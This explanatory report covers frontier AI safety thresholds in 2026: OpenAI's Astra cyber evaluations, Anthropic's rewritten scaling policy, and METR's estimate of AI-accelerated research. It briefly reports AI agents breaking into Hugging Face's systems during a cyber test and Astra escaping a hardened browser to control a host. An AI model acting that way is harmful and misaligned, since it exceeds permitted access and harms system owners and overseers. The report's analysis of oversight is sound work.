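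By 1 September OpenAI had better evidence, described in its *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of turning known software flaws into working attacks. OpenAI suspected that the model might have seen some of the answers in training, so it built a new test from 20 serious flaws made public more recently. During this test, Astra found and used two flaws that nobody had reported. In tests led by experts, it escaped from a hardened browser to run commands on the host computer and went from an ordinary user account to full control of a hardened operating system. These examples come from a few systems, so OpenAI still had to judge whether they met a definition that refers to "many" systems or to new kinds of end-to-end attack.

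OpenAI responded mostly by limiting who could use which features. Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026) reports that only a small group of testers would get the most advanced cyber features. OpenAI also trained Astra to refuse more requests. In a set of jailbreak tests, Astra refused 91.5% of harmful cyber requests, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, only 27 days after first announcing that the model might be Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) calls Astra the most capable model the company had ever broadly deployed.

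OpenAI also stopped some of its frontier training for two weeks, including some of Astra's, and held back one large training run until 28 August. OpenAI tied the two-week pause to an incident in which its agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a site for sharing AI models, during a cyber test. Astra wasn't involved. *OpenAI Slows Frontier AI Training as Astra Nears Critical Cyber Threshold* (Gonzales, 2026) links the slowdown to the models' growing cyber ability. The approaching threshold may have made the company more willing to pause, but the break-in is the more direct explanation. In an update on 18 August, OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had caused "great cost and delays to frontier research".

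### Putting the burden of proof on safety

The "cannot rule out" rule turns an uncertain measurement into a decision. Suppose a test gives a reading *x* with a standard error *s*, and the threshold is *L*. At 95% confidence, a developer can rule out a crossing only if

x + 1.64s < L

and can prove one only if

x − 1.64s > L

Between the two is a grey zone, and the rule treats all of it as crossed.

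In the time-horizon example, the threshold is 32 hours and the standard error is 0.7 doublings, so the grey zone runs from about 14 to 71 hours. The true horizon crosses the threshold in month 12. A developer that follows the "cannot rule out" rule has an even chance of acting by month 8, when the true horizon is 16 hours, while one that waits for proof doesn't reach an even chance until month 16, when the true horizon is 64 hours. The burden of proof alone accounts for this eight-month difference.

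The rule also gives a developer a reason to improve its tests. If it halved the standard error, it wouldn't have to act until a reading of about 21 hours, which in the example gives it a little over two more months. A developer that waits for proof has the opposite incentive, because a noisier test delays when it has to act.

But the rule stops working when models pass every test, because the tests can no longer rule anything out and the answer is "yes" for every later model, whatever it can do. This has nearly happened in biology. When Anthropic revised its policy in February 2026, it wrote that its models passed most of the biology tests it could run quickly, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low. Passing those tests didn't make a strong case that the risk was high, either. The company had supported a trial in a real laboratory, but the results were ambiguous, and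 such studies take so long that stronger models exist by the time they finish.

The High label has spread in a similar way. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 August update* covers new default models for ChatGPT, including for free users, and OpenAI treated them as High in both biology and cybersecurity. This may well be correct, but once the label applies to the free product, outsiders learn little about whether the danger has grown when a new model gets the same label.

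Meanwhile, the safeguards keep causing problems. Anthropic's classifiers use extra computing power and sometimes block legitimate questions. OpenAI warned that its checks on Astra might interrupt long-running tasks unrelated to cybersecurity. There is also a political drawback. Anthropic had hoped that reaching a threshold would help it persuade governments and competitors to act, but it found that announcing "we can't rule it out" was a weak argument to anyone who wasn't already worried.

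### The pledge that Anthropic dropped

This grey zone was one reason Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause if its safeguards weren't ready, the biggest retreat from a threshold so far. The change came in version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, published on 24 February 2026. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* describes it as the end of a "binary trigger".

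Anthropic kept its ASL-3 safeguards. It turned some of the tougher requirements for later models, such as protecting weights from theft by governments, into recommendations for the whole industry. It also promised a Frontier Safety Roadmap, which lists public but non-binding goals, and a Risk Report every three to six months on the overall danger from its models. Outside experts review the Risk Reports only in some circumstances.

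Besides the grey zone, the company's reasons were that governments had become less interested in regulating AI and that some of the higher requirements might be impossible for one company to meet. It cited RAND's view that defending model weights against the most capable governments is "currently not possible".

Karnofsky, who had joined Anthropic and led the rewrite, gives a more personal account in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* (Karnofsky, 2026). Anthropic's leaders saw a reasonable probability that models would cross the next thresholds within two years. He saw no plausible way to build the required defences by then without pausing or doing something with much the same effect. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could therefore have badly damaged the company, and he felt "an enormous amount of pressure" to find that its models lacked the capabilities. He doesn't think Anthropic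 made any unreasonable calls.

Anthropic couldn't easily dispute the consequence of crossing a threshold, so the pressure shifted to whether a model had crossed it. This is a serious problem for the argument that precommitment protects against motivated reasoning, and it would affect any threshold with a burdensome consequence and a test that leaves room for judgement.

Karnofsky also provides the best evidence that thresholds work. He believes Anthropic would not have made its models as resistant to jailbreaks without something very much like the old policy. The work required many departments with their own priorities to cooperate, and a public goal backed by leadership got them to do it. Karnofsky helped design the original idea, so he isn't neutral, but he was arguing for a looser policy, which makes his praise for this part of the old one more believable. He is less sure about security,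 where he worries that the focus on protecting weights drew effort away from many small, dull improvements.

His explanation is that the ASL-3 jailbreak target was ambitious but achievable, and the later targets weren't. A less charitable reading, which also fits the facts, is that the policy worked while compliance was manageable, and the company changed it before compliance could become very burdensome.

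GovAI's analysts were at first rather negative about the rewrite. They thought it made Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks, and that a pause would have been a more credible alarm than any report. They came to see it more favourably, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. The pledge already had an escape clause. The 2023 version let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", such as a reckless competitor about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version broadened this to cover a competitor that was merely about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent safeguards.

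Other critics were angrier. One commenter on the LessWrong copy of *Responsible Scaling Policy v3* recalled more than a dozen times when Anthropic employees had described the policy as binding. The commenter argued that a company hasn't committed to anything if it can change the commitment whenever it likes. Karnofsky replied that he had always discussed escape clauses in his own writing and had expected a new kind of policy to change dramatically. In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, Mowshowitz asks whether the company broke its promises by rewriting the policy. He also points out that Karnofsky wasn't at Anthropic when it made them.

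Karnofsky doesn't believe that any leading company would pause for long because of such a policy. His critics similarly think Anthropic's leaders would always have rewritten the policy before obeying it against their own judgement. If so, the pledge was never going to cause a long pause. Karnofsky concludes that it is better to be honest about this, while his critics say Anthropic should have been honest about it in 2023. The critics' point matters more for judging other companies' thresholds, because outsiders can't tell beforehand which promises a company will keep.

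Like Anthropic, other companies have softened their commitments. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found that several commitments had weakened without a clear justification, and most companies use phrases such as "may consider" for important steps like pausing development. Frequent revision makes the changes hard to follow. According to the changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company published five versions between 24 February and 8 July. Anterola and colleagues note that Anthropic's previous policy postponed setting a cyber threshold, and that version 3.0 dropped the category without setting one.

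### Results just below the line

A company can also keep the threshold and manipulate the reported result. The best-known evidence comes from public services. In the early 2000s, English ambulance services had a target of reaching 75% of life-threatening emergencies within eight minutes. *What's Measured Is What Matters* (Bevan and Hood, 2006) describes records from some services in which an implausible number of response times fell just under eight minutes. Some services had "corrected" their times. Some of the reported improvement was probably real, so the target seems to have changed the service as well as the records.

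Comparable evidence for AI is missing. A developer could avoid the EU's compute threshold by stopping training just short of 10²⁵ operations, but leading companies rarely publish exact figures for training compute, so outsiders would struggle to see a cluster of models below the threshold. A single model just below it would also be weak evidence of avoidance, since developers choose the size of a training run for many reasons.

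Capability tests have produced a few near misses, but these are hard to interpret. In Anthropic's separate trials of help for experts, results twice fell just under the twofold threshold. Either gaming or steady progress towards the threshold could explain this, and there are too few models to tell which. Claude Opus 4 also came close, scoring 2.53 against a threshold of 2.8, and in that case Anthropic chose the more burdensome option. Karnofsky's account of the pressure inside the company is more direct evidence than these results, though it comes from one person at one company.

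### What trends have led to

Few decisions are publicly based on a trend metric, because nobody has promised to act when a curve reaches a certain slope. Forecasters revise their predicted dates, but companies may or may not change their plans.

The clearest decision based on a trend came before the release of Claude Opus 4. When Anthropic released Claude Sonnet 3.7, it judged the model to be well below the ASL-3 threshold, but scores on tests related to biological weapons were rising. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) explains that the company expected future models to be near the threshold soon. It decided to build the stronger safeguards for its next top model before it knew whether they were necessary. The trend influenced when Anthropic began building the safeguards specified by the threshold. OpenAI did something similar in June 2025, when it set out its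 preparations for High biological capability as its models approached that level. Both companies already had a threshold to prepare for, so neither acted on a trend alone.

Companies also use trends to justify leaving safeguards as they are. In July 2026, Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 5 posed no greater chemical or biological risk than Claude Mythos 5 and applied the same ASL-3 protections as before. Comparing each model with an earlier one is efficient, but small increases add up. If every new model scored 10% higher than the last, no single increase would look alarming, but after five models the score would be 61% higher. In its report on Opus 4, Anthropic refused to treat similar scores on a test of creative biology as strong evidence of safety, because gradual changes can hide the crossing of a threshold.

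A forecast can weaken a threshold. In the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic considered how fast it was approaching the threshold and changed what it would have to do on reaching it.

Trends have had more influence on what people in the industry ask for. In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, published the essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. According to the news agency ANI, he called for outside evaluators working inside AI companies, coordination on the pace of progress, and global cooperation. Anthropic committed on its own to letting evaluators in, and Sam Altman promised that OpenAI would do the same. This is a real measure, but it applies regardless of the rate of progress. OpenAI's proposal in November to limit log-perplexity came closer to basing a rule on a trend metric, though it did not specify an initial limit.

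The EU and California laws don't require anyone to act based on the rate of AI progress, and Anterola and colleagues' threshold for that rate is still only a proposal.

Anthropic adopted a threshold of this kind in version 3.0 of its policy, which applies it to a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one year. GovAI points out that the consequence is mild, because Anthropic commits only to pursue the relevant goals in its Roadmap, which are not hard commitments. The earlier policy applied at a lower level of AI research ability and required Anthropic to make an affirmative case that it had reduced the risks to an acceptable level. Anthropic now recommends that the whole industry make a "strong argument" of that kind, but does not promise to make one itself.

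## Anthropic's threshold for AI-driven acceleration in 2026

In 2026 Anthropic had to decide whether it had crossed a threshold it had defined by the slope of a trend. It added its first threshold for AI research in October 2024, covering models that could significantly advance AI development. According to its policy's changelog, it split this threshold in March 2025 into one level for fully automating entry-level research and another for dramatically speeding up the growth of effective compute. The February 2026 rewrite of the policy replaced both levels with a test of whether two years of progress had been made in one year.

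### What METR found missing in May

Anthropic published its first Risk Report in the same month as the rewrite. In it, Anthropic argued that there was very little risk of Claude Opus 4.6, or any weaker Anthropic model, causing a catastrophe by automating research. METR reviewed the argument in May and agreed with the conclusion, but did not think Anthropic's evidence established it.

The evidence included a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to the survey's small sample, coarse questions and framing, and pointed out that Anthropic had counted one missing answer as a "no". METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D"* adds that the case relied substantially on evidence outsiders couldn't see, including Anthropic's internal monitoring for signs of acceleration. METR accepted the conclusion mainly because its own tests, and the lack of any public report of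 Opus 4.6 automating a field, supported it.

METR's most important objection was that the argument did not cover large accelerations short of full automation. If AI did nine-tenths of the research work almost instantly and people did the rest at their old speed, research would go ten times faster, even though no model could replace the researchers. METR recommended that Anthropic report other evidence that would give earlier warning.

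### The July wording

The version of the policy that took effect on 8 July 2026 has two routes to the threshold. Anthropic crosses it if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at no more than five times the cost. It also crosses it if AI progress accelerates dramatically, which roughly means

current rate ≥ 2 × the larger of (expected rate, fastest earlier rate)

The expected rate is the rate Anthropic would expect without significant help from AI. The fastest earlier rate is the highest Anthropic observed over at least three generations of models before AI contributed much. Automation must also plausibly account for a substantial part of the doubling, so that the trend seems likely to lead to even greater acceleration.

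Because the threshold compares progress with its past pace, AI could double the rate of progress without crossing it. For example, if progress without AI would have slowed to half its old pace, and AI restored the old pace, the threshold would not be crossed. Anthropic says in the changelog that it wants to detect the start of dramatic self-improvement, and that AI that only offsets a slowdown might continue to do only that. It also admits that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize".

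Doubling the rate of progress is also much harder than doubling what each researcher gets done. In Anthropic's example, effective compute normally grows ninefold a year, with threefold gains from both computing power and algorithms. Doubling that rate would mean 81-fold growth (9 × 9) in a year. If computing power still grew only threefold, algorithms would have to improve 27-fold, which normally takes three years.

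A simple economic model gives the speed-up that researchers would need. Suppose algorithmic progress depends equally on researchers' labour and on computing power for experiments, so that multiplying the labour by *u* multiplies the pace by √u. Then, with computing power growing as before,

overall speed-up = (1 + √u) / 2

| Researchers' speed-up | Algorithmic speed-up | Overall speed-up |
|---|---|---|
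| 2 | 1.4 | 1.2 |
| 6 | 2.4 | 1.7 |
| 9 | 3 | 2 |
| 12 | 3.5 | 2.2 |

In July, METR's Thomas Kwa estimated the first of these quantities using Anthropic's report that its contributors were merging eight times as much code per day as in 2021–2024. He concluded that coding agents alone had more than doubled researchers' effective output, though he presents this as his own opinion and others at METR disagree (Kwa, 2026). In this model, a twofold speed-up would leave Anthropic well short of its threshold. The model is only a rough guide because it ignores that new ideas tend to get harder to find.

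### "Less than a factor of 2"

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August, covering February to July. The company said that progress had sped up "by less than a factor of 2", so it did not believe that its models had reached the threshold. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns* (2026) explains the judgement behind this: AI assistance had made the company's research significantly faster, but Anthropic did not yet believe that it had doubled the speed. Claude was by then writing a "large majority" of the code that the company merged.

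Anthropic rated the risk from automated research as low. The blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026) finds that the company was less confident in this rating than before, because models were now passing its best tests of research tasks. Anthropic therefore had to rely more on its estimate of the pace of progress.

Anthropic reported in September that the share of its AI research work that Claude "leads", with people supervising, had risen from under 1% in February to 26% in August. This index measures the cause of an acceleration more directly than benchmark scores do. But Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and Claude may lead the easier or less important parts of the work, so its share of the progress could be smaller than 26%.

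According to Zvi's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (RSI is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems), the system card for Claude Opus 5.5, also from September, estimated a speed-up of at least 1.5 times. This was compatible with August's answer but does not rule out a speed-up of 2 times.

METR later compared the public Risk Report with a private version and other internal data. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports METR's conclusion that the public version "overall understates the level of acceleration that was occurring". In *AI is now building AI twice as fast*, the podcast host Luisa Rodriguez says that METR got a speed-up of 1.97 from Anthropic's private numbers. That is below 2, but a reader who saw "less than a factor of 2" could not have known whether the figure was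 1.2 or 1.97.

### Eleven weeks inside the company

METR's staff worked with Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October and published their assessment on 5 November. They saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, records of training compute and algorithmic efficiency, and staff surveys. They also interviewed about 15 key employees. In a few cases Anthropic withheld information that it considered too sensitive.

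In exchange for this access, Anthropic could redact anything non-public from the published version. METR kept the right to say that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. The findings did depend on them, and Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR conceded that the public would have to rely on its judgement far more than was ideal.

The main figure comes from AECI, Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR, quoted in NDTV's *Anthropic Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls*, put this another way, saying that Anthropic had made as much benchmark progress in a year as in the previous two.

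METR judged overall, partly from the redacted evidence, that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. This judgement covers only well-specified tasks, and METR would not have been surprised if the true figure were 1.3 or 3 times. According to Rodriguez, METR's best guess was that about 80% of the current speed-up came from Anthropic's use of AI. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute was not the cause.

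Staff who used the most capable internal model estimated that it made them about 12 times as productive, twice the gain staff reported with Claude Mythos 5 a few months earlier. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reports that these numbers come from interviews and informal Slack polls. In the simple model above, raising the productivity multiple from 6 to 12 would raise the overall speed-up from 1.7 to 2.2. That is surprisingly close to METR's estimate, but people are poor judges of their own productivity, and METR says the reports are hard to interpret.

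### Why 1.9 did not settle the question

The estimate of 1.9 is just below the threshold of 2, but the interval extends well below and well above the threshold. If the errors are roughly normal on a logarithmic scale and the interval is read as a statement of probability, the chance that the true ratio is at least 2 is about 37% with the errors centred on 1.9, or about 56% with them centred on the middle of the interval. The threshold was therefore crossed under a rule that only requires that a crossing cannot be ruled out, but not under a rule that requires proof.

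Anthropic's wording doesn't make clear which of these rules applies. Its 2024 policy used the first rule. The July 2026 version applies if Anthropic "determines" that it observes or expects a doubling, which is closer to requiring proof. The standard for the cause is much lower, because it only has to be plausible that automation is substantially responsible.

#### The baseline

METR compared the recent slope with an average over an earlier period, but the policy specifies the fastest sustained rate. In a hypothetical example, if AECI rose by an average of 10 points a year before October 2025 and by 19 a year since, METR's method would give a ratio of 1.9. If the best three generations before AI contributed much had improved at 13 points a year, the policy's rule would give a ratio of only about 1.5.

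METR warns that its estimate may also be too high because Anthropic's growth from 2023 to 2025 may have been unusually slow, according to *Die Entwicklung der KI schreitet immer schneller voran*, uncutnews.ch's German repost of the assessment. Anthropic's speed-up looks smaller when compared with other companies' models, which could mean that the company was partly catching up. The policy does not specify whether "the pace of AI progress" means Anthropic's progress or the whole industry's.

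The baseline rate could also be too high. If AI was already helping with research in mid-2025, the "before" period includes some of the acceleration. If the true rate without AI were 9 points a year, the ratio in the invented example would be 2.1.

#### Models the public has not seen

METR's estimate includes three unreleased models whose training ended in July, in August or September, and in September or October. The system card for a Claude Haiku model put the estimate at about 1.7, and adding the recent internal models raised it to about 1.9. Zvi concedes that, with public models alone, one could argue that Claude Mythos brought a single jump and that the rate had not otherwise changed.

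The unreleased models should count, since the policy is about what Anthropic observes or expects, and the company uses its strongest internal models for its own research. But counting them means that outsiders cannot check the answer, and that the August and November estimates cover partly different sets of models, because at least two of the three finished training after the period the August report covered.

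Toby Ord's objection applies even with the internal models included. Mythos came from a much larger training run, and such runs tend to bring a one-off gain. Ord gets a speed-up of about 1.4 after allowing for that gain. In the invented example, a one-off gain of 5 points would be enough, leaving 14 of the 19 points for steady growth. Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, replied that the AECI scores were only the unredacted part of METR's case and not the main reason for its conclusion. He may be right, but readers can't weigh the redacted part against Ord's calculation.

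The index can also change. *Predicting Opus 4.8's Time Horizon from its AECI* notes that Anthropic used 11 evaluations for the Opus 4.8 estimate, compared with 25 for earlier launches, and that all the scores on its chart shifted slightly. Even a small shift could move a ratio of 1.97 past a threshold of 2.

#### The cause

A rate of 1.9 is 0.9 above normal. If about 80% of that speed-up is due to AI, simple arithmetic puts AI's contribution at 0.72 and the rate without it at about 1.2, so AI alone would not have doubled the pace. But the policy only requires that the doubling be "substantially attributable" to automation, and 80% would easily meet that clause, as would a much smaller share.

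The timing makes it harder to attribute the acceleration. Growth sped up around October 2025, when Claude became able to write code by itself for hours. METR thought that other causes had probably played a large part at first, and that AI had since become the main one. In METR's view, a new source of data or a research breakthrough could have started the acceleration but would not have sustained it for a year.

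### From "may imminently meet" to crossed

In the first week of November, Anthropic said in its filing to sell shares to the public that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November, Ajeya Cotra argued in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) that it had already done so. Cotra works at METR, but she took no part in the assessment and had not seen the unredacted version. She compared METR's published findings with the policy's two conditions, a doubled pace and a plausible link to automation, and judged that Anthropic met both.

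Her reading is reasonable, especially since the policy also counts a doubling that Anthropic only expects. It depends on treating "about twice" as twice and METR's baseline as close enough to the policy's. She also reasons that doubling the pace would by now require researchers to work about ten times as fast, because the easier discoveries run out sooner. Reaching the threshold would therefore indicate a much greater change inside the company than "double" suggests, though she calls the tenfold figure very uncertain.

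Sam McCandlish, an Anthropic co-founder, neither accepted nor rejected that reading. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reprints his reply, in which he wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own but that it was "hard to say exactly how much" AI was speeding up research. He defended the redactions, saying the details were commercially sensitive and would help others go faster, which would worsen the risks METR was worried about. McCandlish is also Anthropic's responsible scaling officer, and under the policy he and the chief executive have the final say on the company's risk assessments.

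He promised a report within weeks on Anthropic's speed of progress and where it stood against its policy. Before the report came out, a later version of the share filing stated that Anthropic had crossed the threshold, based on its current pace and what it expected from its next models, according to Rodriguez. The company said it was still evaluating the implications.

In about three months, Anthropic's public position went from "not reached" to "may imminently meet" to "crossed". The estimated slope changed much less abruptly. At 1.9 times the old pace, two years' progress takes about 12.6 months, and at twice the old pace it takes 12. That 19-day difference is far too small to separate a safe rate from a dangerous one. People could also use the series to date the start of the acceleration to October 2025, ten months before the August report, and to argue about a jump at Mythos, which they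 could not do from a "no" in August.

### What crossing the threshold requires

The slope by itself obliged Anthropic to do nothing. Under the policy, a company that crosses the threshold plans to

- start ambitious research projects on protecting its models from the world's best-resourced attackers;
- keep logs of all critical AI development work and have AI search them for problems, such as suspicious behaviour by staff or models;
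- examine its models systematically for dangerous goals, and test its own methods of doing so;
- become better at finding ways around its safeguards than the outsiders it pays to look for them.

None of these goals is binding, but once a model crosses the threshold, Anthropic must arrange a full outside review of any Risk Report that covers the model and has significant redactions. The reviewers must have no financial interest in the company. They receive a version with only legally required redactions, and Anthropic asks them to publish comments within 30 days, including on whether the other redactions seem justified.

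This would address some of what made the November dispute hard to resolve. METR could report that most of its best evidence was missing, but the reviewers would also assess Anthropic's reasons for hiding it. They still could not publish the confidential evidence, so outsiders would have to trust someone else's assessment of it.

Crossing the threshold can also require a pause in two narrow cases. If Anthropic has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable model, it must delay development and deployment as needed until it can make a strong argument that it has contained catastrophic risk. It may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If all its competitors at this level can make such arguments, Anthropic must match their safety or delay until it can. Neither rule applies when several companies are close in capability and at least one is careless,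 which seems to be the situation most likely to cause trouble.

### The measures of 30 November

On 30 November, Dario Amodei announced two measures that are not among the policy's plans for what to do when the threshold is crossed. Anthropic will wait 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make future models more capable. It also postponed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January.

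Amodei justified the waiting period by saying that models could soon be able to build their successors without people, and that a wait would stop a new model from immediately starting work on the next one. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* notes that he recommended a wait of 60 to 90 days in the same post. Business Standard describes the shorter period as an experiment, and Amodei said Anthropic might lengthen it.

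The three unreleased models finished training roughly six weeks apart, which suggests how much the length of the wait matters. At that pace, a 14-day wait would have researchers using the previous model about a third of the time. With a wait of 60 days or more, they would never use the newest model, because its successor would arrive first. The shorter wait is therefore a mild brake, but it has the advantage of applying whether the true speed-up is 1.3 or 3, so nobody has to settle the baseline first.

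Amodei said the pretraining delay was meant to give Anthropic time to improve the next model's safeguards, and that no security incident or credible suspicion of one had prompted it. He said the delay had let Anthropic move staff to security and monitoring, and find and fix more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The announcement came less than four weeks after METR's assessment, but Amodei called the delay proactive, so it is hard to attribute it to either the measured slope or the crossing of the threshold. He said Anthropic would wait longer if it was not satisfied with its progress on safety and security by January.
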